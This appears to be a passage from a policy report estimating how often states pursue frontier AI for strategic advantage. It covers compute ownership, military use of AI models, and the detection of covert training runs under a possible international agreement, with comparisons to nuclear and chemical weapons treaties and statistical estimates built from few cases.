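Governments usually own the enrichment plants on their territory or can direct the owners, but most AI computers belong to private companies, often foreign ones. Pilz and colleagues found that companies' share of AI supercomputer performance rose from under 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60% to 15%. El Capitan, the largest known public-sector machine, had 22% of the performance of xAI's Colossus. According to Epoch AI, five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the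 end of 2025.

The American government's capacity therefore depends on its access to private machines and staff, through contracts or legal compulsion. Other governments may have less access to the computers on their soil. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* examined 775 data centre projects outside the United States and found that American companies operate 48% of them when weighted by investment. The Emirati company G42 is to build a five-gigawatt campus in the UAE and run it with several American companies. A host government that wanted to use such a site for a secret project would have to deceive the operator or take over the site, and it could then lose its supply of new chips. Taiwan depended on nuclear fuel suppliers in a similar way in the 1970s.

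China depends less on foreign operators, but outsiders know less about what it has. Pilz and colleagues recorded computers equal to about 110,000 H100 chips in China in March 2025, compared with 850,000 in the United States. Because their data cover only 10% to 20% of the world total, they think the true figures are five to ten times higher. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* stresses that estimates vary widely. China's own chip industry is still small. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an estimate that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

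The 33 countries that host chips are a bad denominator, because hosting chips is a poor guide to control over them. A cautious analyst could count only the United States and China, or add Britain, France and Saudi Arabia, which have at least a share in a model above 10^25 FLOP. Counting only the first two fits the definition of frontier capacity better in 2026. Adding the other three gives slightly more cases, but those countries are now well behind.

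### Military use of frontier models

The broadest definition of pursuit is any use of a frontier model by armed forces or intelligence agencies. The United States openly meets this definition. By July 2025 its Department of Defense had awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In June 2025 Anthropic announced that American national security agencies were already using Claude models built for them.

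Evidence on China comes mostly from outside observers. In October 2025, Reuters reported, based on procurement notices, patents and research papers, that Chinese military bodies were adopting DeepSeek's models. These models scored close to the best American ones, but none is among the 33 that Epoch placed above 10^25 FLOP. Whether China counts may therefore depend on whether "frontier" refers to performance or training compute. In *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People’s Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition*, Stokes (2024) warned an American commission that military AI poses special analytical challenges.

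Military cyber units, which about 60 states had by 2018, are the closest historical parallel to military use of frontier AI, because they are also legal, carry little stigma and rely on civilian skills. The parallel suggests that nearly every state able to use frontier models for military purposes will do so. Uptake should be faster than it was for cyber units, which governments have to set up, because an officer can start using a commercial model with an ordinary subscription. For the same reason, uptake should be weaker evidence that a government has decided to pursue a military capability.

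Because frontier models are general-purpose, this definition is too broad to reveal intent. The same model can summarise a personnel file, find a flaw in an enemy's network or help choose a target, and a contract announcement may not specify which use the buyer wants. On the broad definition, the count is two of two. If pursuit required using a frontier model to select targets, attack networks or design weapons, the count would be much less certain, because governments rarely publish such details. The broad rate is also a poor prior for more alarming activities, just as the share of states with a chemical industry is a poor guide to the share that make nerve gas.

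### State projects aimed at a decisive advantage

A narrower definition counts only government-organised efforts to build AI that would give the state a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no rival could resist it. Such an effort is closer to the pursuit of a nuclear weapon because it requires a decision and a goal. Both are hard to find in the documents published so far.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most intellectual work). This was advice to the government, so it should not count as a programme. A year later, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, under which the Department of Energy applies AI to scientific research. His executive order compared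 the mission's urgency and ambition with those of the Manhattan Project. The mission is therefore a state project with a strategic purpose, but its main declared aim is faster scientific discovery.

China has a similarly ambiguous case. *Wuhan's AI Development*, from CSET at Georgetown University, describes a project in Wuhan involving Huawei, a government development zone and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences that works on AGI. The project is testing an approach that combines large models with agents that learn by interacting with their surroundings, and there are plans to extend it nationwide. The project is linked to the state and aims at general intelligence, but its sponsors could want that for economic growth alone.

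A coder who required a stated goal of dominance would record no cases in either country, while one who accepted strategic ambition plus state money would record both. The second coder would then have little reason to exclude the 185 government-backed projects that CNAS tracks, which are tied to national strategic interests and mostly rely on foreign suppliers. Treating them all as bids for dominance would repeat the error of the chemical weapons lists that recorded capability as pursuit.

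The obvious comparison for frontier AI is the nuclear programmes of states with enrichment or reprocessing (ENR) plants. In both cases only a few states have the means, the investment is very large, and fear of a rival gives governments a motive. About three in five ENR states sought a bomb at some time. Capable states without a bomb were seeking one in about a third of their state-years up to 2002.

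Private ownership of AI considerably weakens the comparison with nuclear weapons. No company was going to build a nuclear bomb for commercial reasons, so a government that wanted one had to start a programme. AI companies are already trying to build the most capable models they can, so a government could wait and take control late. It might gain a decisive advantage without ever running a project that a researcher would record. This would make the recorded rate of pursuit lower for AI than for nuclear weapons even if governments wanted the advantage just as much.

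Nuclear weapons activity was more common among capable states before the NPT (41%) than after it (16%). The earlier figure may be the better guide for frontier AI, which has no comparable treaty or strong taboo. A state AI project could also be faster than a nuclear one. Pakistan took 15 years from the start of its programme to its first weapon, by Jo and Gartzke's dates, which gave other governments time to notice and respond. Developers release new frontier models every few months, and a state project could begin and finish between two editions of a dataset.

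*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* surveyed six professional forecasters and five policy experts about the first AI system able to speed up AI research tenfold. Assuming that someone builds it in the United States by 2035, the participants gave a 34% chance that the project is government-led, meaning that the government decides when training starts and stops and also acquires the finished model. The forecasters averaged 28% and the experts 40%. The participants gave a 46% chance that the armed forces or intelligence agencies would control a government-led project, which implies about a 16% chance, under the same assumption, that they control the project that builds the system.

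The researchers had supplied base rates from 35 past American innovations. Government projects accounted for 23% of past AI developments, 40% of general-purpose technologies, 57% of dual-use technologies, 63% of ambitious science and engineering projects and 78% of megaprojects. Frontier AI arguably belongs to all five groups, so the base rate again depends on the choice of reference class. The 34% forecast lies between the two lowest rates, but the average 90% interval ran from 11% to 61%. The forecast concerns who will build a system, and a government-led project could have peaceful aims, so it is better treated as a forecast of state control than as a rate of weapons pursuit.

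### Secret work in breach of an agreement

No binding international agreement limits the training of frontier models, so no state has had the chance to break one, and the base rate of violations is undefined.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes an agreement whose violations would include unmonitored or oversized training runs, undeclared chip clusters and banned research. A future count would depend on which of these violations it included. A government might hide a cluster from inspectors merely to protect a commercial or military secret.

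If the agreement restricts chips, the closest historical parallel is the NPT, because advanced chips, like enriched uranium, are scarce, physical and hard to make. Between 21% and 33% of capable NPT members sought a weapon after joining. If the agreement restricts research, the Biological Weapons Convention is closer, because laboratories can do forbidden work alongside permitted work with the same staff and equipment. At most 6% to 13% of its capable members are known or alleged to have broken it, though some breaches may have gone unnoticed because there are no inspections. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check research limits, including methods for finding covert projects, but it ranks them by informal judgements of their benefits and drawbacks.

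Large AI facilities are hard to hide. Colossus needed an estimated 300 megawatts in March 2025, as much power as 250,000 American households use. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that outsiders could detect most facilities down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if the owner makes no effort to conceal them. If the owner tries to conceal them, outsiders cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

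A hidden facility with 100,000 H100 chips could complete about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, three-quarters of the compute used for Grok-3. This estimate assumes that each chip performs about 10^15 operations a second and, following Pilz and colleagues, that training runs use about 40% of that capacity. A facility with 10,000 chips could complete a tenth as much, roughly the scale of GLM-4-Plus. A state could therefore secretly come close to the largest known training run of mid-2025, but it would fall further behind each year if open development continued. Under a global halt, the frontier would stay still, so the same facility would be much more dangerous.

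A violator would also look for the easiest rule to evade. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that the chance of detecting a violation is approximately the chance at the weakest part of the inspection system. If inspectors would catch 95% of diverted chips but only 40% of secret clusters, a rational violator would build a secret cluster, and the chance of detection would be about 40%. The argument assumes that the violator knows where the system is weak and can choose freely. Iraq exploited roughly this kind of weakness in the 1980s by keeping its nuclear weapons work away from inspected sites.

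There would be less time to catch a violator than in the nuclear cases. Iraq had to hide its programme for about eight years, whereas a training run may last a few months. Private developers complicate the count further, because past treaty data cover only what states did, and a company could break the rules without its government's knowledge or while officials deliberately avoided asking. However, a secret AI project might produce more whistleblowers than a secret reactor did, because AI researchers can move between employers and countries, and some fear the technology they build.

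The governments that signed would not be a random sample either. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes worldwide political will comparable to that behind the American response to the September 2001 attacks. Governments that alarmed might have little desire to cheat. But the paper notes that some would still have a reason to, because a country that develops more capable AI keeps much of the benefit while everyone shares the risk of catastrophe.

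### What two or five cases can establish

Statistical methods can estimate a rate from only two cases, but the uncertainty is very wide. A common approach starts with a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After finding k cases among n states, the mean estimate is (k + 1) ÷ (n + 2). The 95% interval covers the middle 95% of the updated probability distribution. For two cases in two states, the probability that the true rate is below p is p^3, and setting this to 2.5% gives a lower limit of 29%.

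| Cases found | Possible application | Average estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | Any military use, United States and China | 75% | 29–99% |
| 1 of 2 | Project for decisive advantage, one ambiguous case accepted | 50% | 9–91% |
| 0 of 2 | Project for decisive advantage, neither accepted | 25% | 1–71% |
| 0 of 5 | Same, with Britain, France and Saudi Arabia added and no cases there | 14% | 0.4–46% |
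| 0 of 0 | Breach of an AI agreement | 50% | 2.5–97.5% |

The last row is the uniform prior because there are no observations to update it. Counting either the Genesis Mission or the Wuhan project as a decisive-advantage project raises the average estimate for that category from 25% to 50%. In the nuclear data, counting one more of the 32 ENR states as a pursuer, in addition to the current 19, raises the share by only three percentage points.

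These intervals also assume that states are independent draws from a larger population, which is probably wrong. The United States and China watch each other closely, and a project in one would make a project in the other more likely. Two linked cases carry less information than two independent ones, so the real uncertainty is greater. There is also no large population to draw from. The intervals make most sense as estimates for the next state to reach the frontier, which may be an ally dependent on American chips and quite unlike the first two.

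With so little data, the choice of prior can matter more than the cases. Suppose an analyst considers eight other states without a project equally relevant and adds them to the count. The estimate from two cases in two states then falls from 75% to 25%. The estimate from no cases in five states falls from 14% to about 7%, and its upper limit falls from 46% to 23%. The new estimates depend mostly on the eight added states, so the analyst needs a good argument for including them.

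Counting years does not help much yet. If the five states have had frontier capacity for an average of three years each, they provide 15 state-years. Even a start rate of 18% a year would produce no starts in that time about one time in 20. The comparable rate for states with an ENR plant was about 1.1%, so the AI record is still too short to distinguish a rate like the nuclear one from a rate 16 times as high.

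### Published estimates of covert projects

Published work contains several figures that bear on the probability of a covert AI project, but hardly any direct estimates of it. The most explicit numbers about a future agreement come from AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project presents the scenario as a recommendation, not as a prediction. Dave Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that the scenario's individual authors gave the plan a 3% to 15% chance of happening. They also estimated about a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years.

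A 48% chance of collapse over ten years is about 6.3% a year if the risk is constant. That includes collapse after an election, an open withdrawal or a war, so it doesn't measure secret cheating. Cheating could also be more likely than this figure suggests, because an unnoticed covert project might leave the agreement intact. One branch of the scenario assumes a covert project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25% of the world's roughly 200 million. This assumption doesn't indicate how likely a government is to start such a project.

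*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models a race between two players and assumes at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if they fail to cooperate. Given its other assumptions, breaking an agreement to cooperate looks rational only to a player who sees at least a 74% chance of winning that way. This result could become part of a prior if someone estimated how often leaders hold such beliefs. Leaders who doubted the danger would need less confidence to cheat, and research showing overconfidence among security officials suggests that some would misjudge their chances.

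Other work describes the chance of detection without giving a number. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which advocates an international halt, considers it highly unlikely that anyone could keep a training run spread over many sites secret (*Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*). A high chance of being caught should deter some governments, but it does not establish how many would try.

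A model of secret nuclear programmes keeps these two questions apart. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) calculates the risk of an undetected programme over T years as

R(T) = ∫ λ(t) × [1 − Pr(D_t)] dt, from 0 to T

λ is the rate at which states attempt a secret programme, and Pr(D_t) is the chance of detecting it at time t. If states attempt 1% a year and inspectors detect 90% of attempts, the risk R over ten years is 1%, rising to 5% if inspectors detect only half. Strictly, R is the expected number of undetected attempts, which approximates a probability only when it is small. The model sets detection near 90% to match the standard that international nuclear inspectors aim for, but the rate for hidden AI clusters may be lower. The same formula could be used for AI, but the base rate λ is missing, and research on detection cannot supply it.

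Until someone estimates λ for AI, the treaty record can provide a rough substitute. Among capable members of the three weapons treaties, the share that broke their promise runs from about 4%, the low figure for chemical weapons, to 33%, the high figure for nuclear weapons. At those rates, the chance that at least one signatory would cheat is 8% to 56% with two signatories and 19% to 87% with five. These ranges are calculated from historical data, and no published forecast supports them. They assume that signatories decide independently, and the 4% figure is itself an upper limit. They also reflect treaties in force for between 29 and 56 years. A ten-year figure would be lower if AI programmes started at the same pace as weapons programmes, but AI technology moves faster.

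Researchers could improve on this with the method used to forecast American government control of AI. At a workshop, they could give forecasters and arms control experts the treaty record, the estimates of detectable facility size and a precise definition of a breach, then ask them to estimate the chance that a named signatory would cheat within ten years. This might not narrow the range by much, because participants in the American study barely changed their estimates after discussion and seeing reference class data.
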